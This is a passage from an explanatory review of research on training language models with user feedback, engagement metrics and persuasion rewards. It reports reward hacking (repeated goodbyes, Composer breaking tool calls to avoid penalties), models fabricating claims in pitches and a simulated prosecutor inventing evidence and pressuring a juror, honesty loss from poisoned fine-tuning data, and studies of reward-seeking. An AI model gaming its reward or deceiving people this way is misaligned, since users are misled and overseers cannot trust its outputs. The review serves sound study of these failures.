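|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280, but training changed the model's tone in all its messages, including the 99.9 percent that nobody marked. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 percent. If the helpfulness scores keep the Bradley–Terry scale on which Meta trained them, a drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline model's replies about 56 times in 100. With the lower weight on hearts, they would prefer the baseline's replies about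 52 times in 100.

The goodbyes arose because users often end a conversation with a heart, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely to get one as the average message. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, and the language model learned to produce them. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, most often when the user's message was unclear.

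These goodbyes are a conspicuous case of reward hacking, but they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would add only about 2 percent to the number of hearts, which rose 28 percent. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone is harder to judge than a misplaced goodbye, because a lonely person might give a kinder reply a heart whether they benefit from it or get more comfort than useful help.

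The reward model predicted hearts well, so poor prediction does not explain these problems. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. The lack of paired comparisons wasn't a serious obstacle either. When Han and colleagues broke up a public set of annotated pairs into single labeled replies, a reward model trained on them was only 3 percent less accurate at choosing the better of two replies. The reward model for hearts was, however, poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

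Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention, which Meta cares about. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who enjoy chatbots may simply give more hearts and also stay longer. Retention is also only a proxy for benefit to the user, so the correlation doesn't show that a hearted reply was good for the person who read it.

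Before training, Meta tried to filter out hearts on unsafe replies, but this barely reduced the bias against refusals. Its practical remedy was to keep the weight on hearts low. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) compares two ways of combining several rewards for AI search on the social platform RedNote: a "gated" method and simply adding the rewards up. In general, gating means that a reply has to pass one check before another reward counts. RedNote's trained model improved engagement in a live test and produced few bad answers. But the live test compared it with a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show how much the gating contributed.

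### When engagement is the goal

Meta's other project measured success differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to increase engagement, which is measured by breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active) and depth (the average amount of activity among users who were active at all).

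For these builders, engagement is the goal itself rather than a proxy. A character that keeps people talking is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its makers wanted, whether or not users are glad of it later. Nie and colleagues say the product centers on entertainment, social connections and well-being, but they report no measurement of well-being. Their gains in engagement could come from better conversations or from ones that are harder to stop, and in the earlier model of social media, both can produce sessions of the same length.

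Nie and colleagues used curated labels as a proxy for user behavior, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a preference model trained on their choices supplied the main reward. Other classifiers learned from what users did, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. These signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team relied mainly on the annotators.

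After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the one before it in a week-long A/B test. The table shows each new version's change in engagement and its win rate, which is how often the preference model scored its reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
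| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Most versions increased engagement, although some of the gain came from new features. For example, letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent in version 9. Some general abilities declined. By version 7, the model scored 50.5 percent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68 percent for the standard Llama model of the same size, though later versions recovered part of the loss.

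Version 12 was the clear failure. It had the highest win rate on users' conversations, but depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into regions where the reward was unreliable, the same overoptimization that OpenAI's researchers had measured in 2022. The win rates that revealed the problem came from the preference model, which had learned from annotators. The published results do not show that classifiers trained on users' reactions caused the overoptimization. Curated labels did not prevent it here, and only a live test of actual behavior confirmed that the model had become worse.

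The lesson Meta drew from this failure is less certain. Nie and colleagues recommend keeping win rates below 65 percent and say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within that limit, but they report 68.1 percent for version 14, which also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Disagreement between the two win rates, which they also recommend watching, may be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A single failure is too little evidence to establish either rule.

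### Four faults in users' signals

Although the preference model was the one that failed, Nie and colleagues also decided against using the reaction classifiers as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They had found four faults in the underlying data:

- Users often withhold a thumbs-up from an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. The classifier then prefers wordy answers to useful questions.
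- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the goodbyes in Meta's experiment with hearts.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A classifier can make good predictions by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
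- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the next reaction. The classifier can pick up on that mood and pay too little attention to the latest reply.

All four are systematic errors. The last two should matter less when a builder compares several replies to the same message, because the topic and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate. The first two favor certain kinds of reply, so comparing candidates does not remove them.

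Meta kept two of the signals, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation, for the more limited purpose of helping to choose fine-tuning examples. Its models write several replies to a message, the preference model and the reaction classifiers help rank them, and the best reply becomes an example if it scores high enough. Picking the best of eight replies can make any given reply at most eight times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in the earlier example a one-point lead made one reply 22,000 times as likely as another. But the eightfold limit applies to each round of selection, so a bias could still build up over 15 versions.

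Correcting the reward may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history, since a language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. Flaws in behavioral data can therefore affect a model through the text it continues as well as through the reward.

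Random disagreement among annotators did much less harm. In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A preference model trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for a model trained only on unanimous verdicts and 66.8 percent for an untrained model. When tested on single, noisy judgments instead, the trained models scored at most about 1 point above the untrained one. Noise barely affected training, but in the test labels it nearly hid the improvement, so clean labels were most valuable for checking the result.

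Fresh labels also improved accuracy. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons but only 57.2 percent of October's. Adding the October data raised its accuracy on October's comparisons to 72.1 percent. The chatbot, its users and the mix of conversations may all have changed in that time, which is one argument for collecting reactions continuously.

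### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes a programming editor, has taken that argument furthest. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of working programmers. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours.

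The main advantage of training on real users' reactions is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate the user. Companies usually train coding models in artificial environments, where they can copy a computer quite faithfully but not the person giving the instructions. Because the cycles are short, nearly all the data also come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of overoptimization.

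In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and replies arrived 10.3 percent faster. Kept edits are better evidence than hearts, since a programmer who keeps a change usually has some reason to think it works. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the tools it calls to read files or run commands when it edits a project. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 20 percent chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because Cursor discards the example. Breaking the call therefore gives a higher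 average reward whenever the chance of success is below one half. Declined payments caused the same kind of selection bias. Cursor fixed Composer's problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer could benefit from asking, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. At Meta, users' thumbs ratings had discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many. Both rewards depended on what happened right after a question, not on whether the question had been worth asking.

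Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, while in production people who need working code will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument has some merit, because live training gives models no fake environment to exploit. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

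However, Jackson and colleagues attach a condition to the argument. Improving the score leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and whether it does is the point in dispute. Their examples give the argument only limited support. Monitoring of the editing rate exposed the excessive questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that user complaints exposed the broken tool calls.

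Users help expose a hack when it annoys them. A broken tool call wastes a programmer's time, but flattery is pleasant, and the people who tried OpenAI's update in its A/B test liked it. The wider public helped expose the problem within days, which supports Cursor's claim that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but by then the model had reached ordinary users. Users can also miss faults in code. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months, and the edit that introduced it counts as a success until someone finds the hole.

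Frequent updates let companies both introduce and fix errors faster. OpenAI watched its update for two days before acting, long enough for a five-hour cycle to produce nine new versions. Cursor also still uses simulation. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* says the next model's large-scale reinforcement learning closely emulates the real Cursor environment.

### Complaints, praise and mouse movements

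All these systems reduce a user's reaction to a number, although people often explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such explanations in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat contains ordinary use of OpenAI's GPT models, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative, so written complaints are far more common than hearts.

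Praise was a risky signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when the researchers read examples, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Some were deliberately encouraging it to break its safety rules. Complaints were more trustworthy in that most were about poor answers rather than refusals. Fewer than 3 percent of the replies were refusals, and the share was about the same whether the user praised the reply, criticized it or did neither. OpenAI has similarly observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

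Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. For 20,000 conversations in which a user had criticized a reply, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new reply, either with or without seeing the complaint. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies. For comparison, they also used new replies to randomly chosen prompts, and tried KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely. The table shows the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

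| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism as reward (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to criticized prompts, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies to criticized prompts, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

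Training a model to imitate a stronger one on random prompts worked better than using users' praise and criticism as a reward, and the difference was clear for Mistral. Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With LMSYS data, showing it the complaint raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score and again lowered both WildBench scores.

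Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. A complaint often adds a new requirement, such as labels on a chart. A reply that meets the requirement may be exactly what that user wanted, but it includes something the original request didn't ask for. Some of the weakness may also come from errors in finding the complaints. The researchers used a language model to detect feedback, and it found only 36 percent of the feedback messages in fully labeled conversations.

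Mouse movements are even more plentiful than complaints, because users produce them without deciding to give feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid crowd workers to question two chatbots side by side and say which reply they preferred. A website recorded each worker's mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking. Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 percent. Workers tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and to read more of it.

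The true gain may be smaller. Chang and colleagues used all 695 comparisons to select the 50 most useful measurements, then tested the model on parts of the same data, which tends to inflate accuracy. A version that used every measurement reached 61 percent. Most of the tasks also came from only 27 people, whose habits may not be typical.

The researchers next used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone improved the average grade by 0.12 points over supervised fine-tuning. With mouse data but no gaze data, the reward model was 63 percent accurate and the improvement was 0.35 points. Using both made the reward model slightly more accurate, but the improvement was only 0.19 points. Chang and colleagues suspect that this reward model had overfitted to noise in the gaze data.

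The study resembles the small survey that *The Inversion Problem* proposed for the smart pantry. It uses people's stated choices to interpret their mouse movements, so a long pause over a reply counts as approval only to the extent that pauses went with approval in the sample. That relationship could break down once a company trains on it. People also linger over confusing text, so a model rewarded for holding their attention might learn to write replies that take longer to read. In this study, training with mouse data instead made replies about a tenth shorter than those of the fine-tuned models. But there was only one round of training, on replies that people had already read, so the models had no chance to learn what else makes people pause.

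## Does training for sales or approval teach a model to deceive?

OpenAI's flattering update to ChatGPT combined several changes, so the effect of the reward is hard to separate from the rest. Meta's experiment with hearts did isolate the reward, but live conversations seldom come with a set of facts for checking each reply. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change only the reward and find false claims by comparing the model's text with the product description or court record it was supposed to stick to. The drawback is that the buyers, voters and jurors in these experiments are nearly always other language models.

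### Pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

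GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 invented people. Each of them read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and picked one message. Under rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience picked, and the researchers discarded the other. Text feedback, a second method, also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 had thought. In both methods, the audience's choice is the measure of success and also determines which text the model imitates.

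The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell an invented detail from a real one. After training with text feedback, one pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, although the article reported at least 78. The error is systematic because such an audience rewards appealing claims whether or not they are true.

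GPT-4o compared the test messages with their sources and flagged the bad ones. The table gives the percentage it flagged, averaged over three rounds of judging.

| Fault | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
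| Populist campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| False claims in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's best-known result, that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different methods of training Llama. The "sales" were an audience's choices between two pitches, not purchases. With rejection fine-tuning, the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3 percent of the time, which is 6.3 points above an even split, and misleading pitches rose by only 5.7 percent. With text feedback, the trained model won 55.9 percent of the time, and misleading pitches rose by 14.0 percent,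 from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of all pitches, or about three more in 1,024. Even this small difference is doubtful, because in two of the three rounds the judge flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training.

Qwen's posts are much stronger evidence. The share with false claims nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 posts to 49, and all three rounds of judging gave similar results. The audience preferred the trained model's posts 57.5 percent of the time. Picking the better of two posts can at most double the share with false claims, so the model must have done more than match the selected posts. It may have learned a general habit of adding vivid detail.

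In other results, success did not rise as honesty fell. Llama's posts became more popular while their false claims became rarer. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misleading pitches by more than half, but the audience picked its pitches barely more often. Training with a reward that doesn't depend on truth seems to let honesty change, usually for the worse, whether or not dishonesty helps the model win.

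### Can simulated buyers stand in for real ones?

To check one of their results with people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the simulated figure. This suggests that the simulated buyers' choices were realistic, at least for sales pitches.

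But the participants never received the product. A customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims this way. Whether that would make a trained model more honest depends on how the company measures success. If it counts clicks or sales and ignores returns, its measure leaves out what customers discover after buying, much as the simulated audience's feedback did.

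The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the invented biographies with demographic profiles, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose more clearly under text feedback, from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and every round of judging showed an increase. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Only the increases in misleading pitches and populist rhetoric held up well with both audiences, and populist rhetoric isn't necessarily deceptive.

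The automatic judge agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 examples for misleading pitches and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Only ten of the pitches were honest, too few to detect a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest pitches. At that error rate, false alarms would make up more than two-fifths of the flags behind a measured rate of 2.28 percent. They wouldn't matter much if they were equally common before and after training, but if the trained model makes more claims per pitch, the judge has more chances to make a mistake.

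### A prosecutor that invents evidence

A later experiment made fabrication easier to identify by limiting what the model could say. For *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. After each turn, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, and the reward was

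the juror's final probability − its starting probability,

plus a small bonus for following the required format. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

Training for 100 steps raised the average shift in the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a maximum of 0.9. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Nobody had instructed them to do any of this. The behavior carried over to two settings outside the training, in which the models had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

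The effect is much larger than in El and Zou's experiment, probably in part because reinforcement learning can keep strengthening whatever works, while choosing between two messages applies only mild pressure. By the end of training, the smaller model also used false information more often with a stubborn juror (nearly every trial) than with a neutral one (73 percent of trials).

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 trials to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, after adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't prove that any strategy moved the juror. They do suggest that the models could have improved by honest means, although the reward didn't favor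 those means over dishonest ones.

### Do the models know that they are lying?

A model deceives in the usual sense if it presents a claim that it recognizes as false. To find out whether the prosecutors did this, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims made by versions of each model saved at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asked each version whether the claims were accurate about the case. They asked some of these questions directly and others mid-trial, while the model was still playing the prosecutor.

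Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, but later versions of the models were worse at recognizing them. Models also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. So some fabrications were probably errors the model hadn't noticed rather than deliberate lies. The juror ends up with the same false belief either way, but errors and lies may need different remedies.

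The researchers trained the models to recognize false claims, in case they were failing to notice their own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used misaligned strategies, the paper's term for distortion and coercion, almost as often as before. Explaining which strategies were forbidden wasn't enough either. Some models' written reasoning showed that they knew the rules, but they still broke them in their arguments.

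### What the safeguards achieved

Fine-tuning on a small set of good examples reduced misaligned strategies, but the reduction did not fully last. Wei and colleagues collected arguments that contained no misaligned strategies and fine-tuned the models on 614 of them before reinforcement learning. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini and a list of strategies in the instructions, the smaller model used 45 percent fewer misaligned strategies and the larger one 16 percent fewer. Once reinforcement learning began to reward conviction, both models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, though they still used fewer than models trained without the examples.

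Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each kind of misaligned strategy that a judge found in a trial. After 200 steps, this had reduced misaligned strategies by 57 percent for the smaller model and 55 percent for the larger. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples increased the reductions to 72 and 61 percent. However, the models' persuasiveness improved less. The best combination improved the average shift by 31 percent for the smaller model and 49 percent for the larger, compared with about 76 and 132 percent when the researchers rewarded conviction alone.

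The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because of how it counts offenses. A prosecutor loses 0.3 for inventing one fact and nothing more for inventing another five. Inventing facts still increases the prosecutor's expected reward if it raises the probability of conviction by more than 0.3.

The reductions may be smaller than they look, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. A prosecutor trained to avoid that model's flags could learn partly to behave better and partly to word misaligned strategies so that the model misses them. An independent judge, or people reading a sample of the trials, could show how much of the reductions came from better behavior.

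### A few bad examples and a few biased users

A model can also learn dishonesty from text it imitates, even when nobody rewards persuasion. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed mistaken medical advice into an ordinary set of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned two open models on the mixture. They tested honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A typical question might cast the model as a salesperson whose product contains a harmful substance.

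Adding bad examples equal to 1 percent of the ordinary data left Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on one part of MASK 25 percent lower than before fine-tuning, and more than 30 percent lower than after fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8 percent. The models' scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests hardly changed in the mixtures tested, so a company that checked only abilities would have missed the drop in honesty.

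In an earlier experiment, a network learned to read digits from data with 100 random labels for every correct one. Here, about one bad example per hundred good ones did noticeable damage. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the kind of error probably matters. Unlike random labels, wrong medical advice repeats the same fault, and the model may generalize it to other subjects.

The 1 percent figure isn't a general threshold, though. On a second test, DeceptionBench, Llama gave deceptive answers 25.7 percent of the time after fine-tuning on clean data and 21.1 percent with 5 percent bad examples. The rate rose to 30.6 percent with 30 percent bad examples, then fell to 26.7 percent with 50 percent. Qwen's results were more regular, rising from 18.9 percent with clean data to 26.3 percent with 20 percent bad examples.

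Biased feedback is closer to what companies collect. Concern about it goes back at least to 2024, when Williams and colleagues studied targeted manipulation. Wei and colleagues cite that study among earlier evidence that optimizing for human feedback can make models more deceptive. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested how many biased users it takes to have this effect. They invented 50 situations in which someone asks an AI therapist for help, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who feels a strong urge to binge. GPT-4o-mini played both benign users and biased ones, whose attitudes could lead them to approve of bad advice, and rated each conversation for user satisfaction. They then trained Llama to imitate the 10,000 best-rated conversations out of about 20,000.

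| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The paper emphasizes the result when 10 percent of users are biased, but this is the weakest part of the evidence. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so the rise from 27.9 to 30.5 percent amounts to four or five answers, and the rate was lower with 20 percent biased users than with 10. The increase at 50 and 100 percent is more convincing. On MASK, making 5 percent of users biased lowered one honesty score from 47.8 to 44.9, which is consistent with the same effect but inconclusive.

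Training on the top-rated half of conversations can also magnify a minority's influence. If a tenth of users are biased and all their conversations are in the top half, they supply a fifth of the training data. Among real users, this minority could have even more influence if people who enjoy bad advice also rate replies more often, which the simulation didn't include. Hu, Wang and colleagues say that simulated people can't capture the full variety of real ones, and that recruiting truly biased users would be difficult and raise privacy problems.

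### The goal, the metric or the grader

These experiments show how the models behaved, but not what they had learned to pursue. A model that invents a silicone case may be trying to write whatever buyers will choose. It may instead have picked up a habit of adding vivid detail, without considering buyers at all. Or it may be trying to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*.

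Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but either can occur without the other. A December 2026 post in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* gives the example of a simple game-playing agent that spun a boat around to collect reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The agent was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat on its tests because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as it should.

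The experiment with broken promises tried to detect reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3. It is not enough to teach a model that graders like a certain behavior and see whether the behavior becomes more common, because the model might conclude that users like it too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain their solution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the research. They train two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader wants a behavior and the developer wants its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

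how often the first copy shows the behavior − how often the second copy does.

The difference in how often the model broke a promise to finish a task was 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 points earlier. According to the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, the late version broke its promise about as often before it was given any documents as after it was given documents stating that the grader rewards finished tasks. Documents stating that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behavior.

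The researchers also tested the model on coding style, where obeying the grader isn't wrong in itself. The model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. That counts against the explanation that training simply made the model more responsive to any stated preference.

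Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may not make every model seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and could not. This is a single failed replication, done as a course project, so it doesn't overturn the original result.

Theoretical work tries to explain when such training would teach a model to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has room for 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can succeed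 in about 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds of task, but in only about 10 if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 10,000 attempts either way. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking won out even when it was very rare at the start.

If the hypothesis holds, it complicates the argument that abundant data helps because it contains more varied situations. Varied training stopped the agent from gathering shields after the monsters had gone, because the habit earned it fewer apples in the new situations. Reward-seeking doesn't lower a model's reward as long as the model guesses the grader's wishes correctly. A vast log of hearts and thumbs-up ratings covers many subjects but rewards pleasing the user nearly everywhere, so training on it might favor a general strategy of seeking approval. This is an inference from a toy model, and neither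 Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues used commercial logs.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor because they lead to high scores, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Reinforcement learning can also encourage good behavior. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A reward-seeking model might earn many of the same scores, because benchmarks also grade its behavior. Giving two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about what graders reward would help show whether its good behavior depends on those beliefs.

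## Does filtering out low-quality text produce a better-behaved model?

Behavioral data can shape a model even when no reward depends on it, because builders can use likes and shares to choose the text the model learns to imitate. As a precaution, builders usually remove poor text before training. This can protect a model's abilities when computing power is limited, but the evidence that it improves behavior is mixed. In several experiments, models behaved better when researchers kept some bad text, rewrote it or added good examples.

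### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens when a finished chatbot model gets another round of pretraining on social media posts. They sorted public Twitter posts in two ways. The first used length and engagement. Junk posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no reactions. The second used content. GPT-4o-mini labeled clickbait, conspiracy theories and empty boasting as junk, and accurate, thoughtful posts as high quality. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76 percent of the time.

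Each junk and control set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures containing 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent junk. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions and answers. The 0 percent model, which is the control, had as much extra training as the others, so comparing them with it separates the effect of the junk from the effect of the training.

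The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B, with posts sorted by engagement. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the others.

| Measure (0 to 100) | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
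| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

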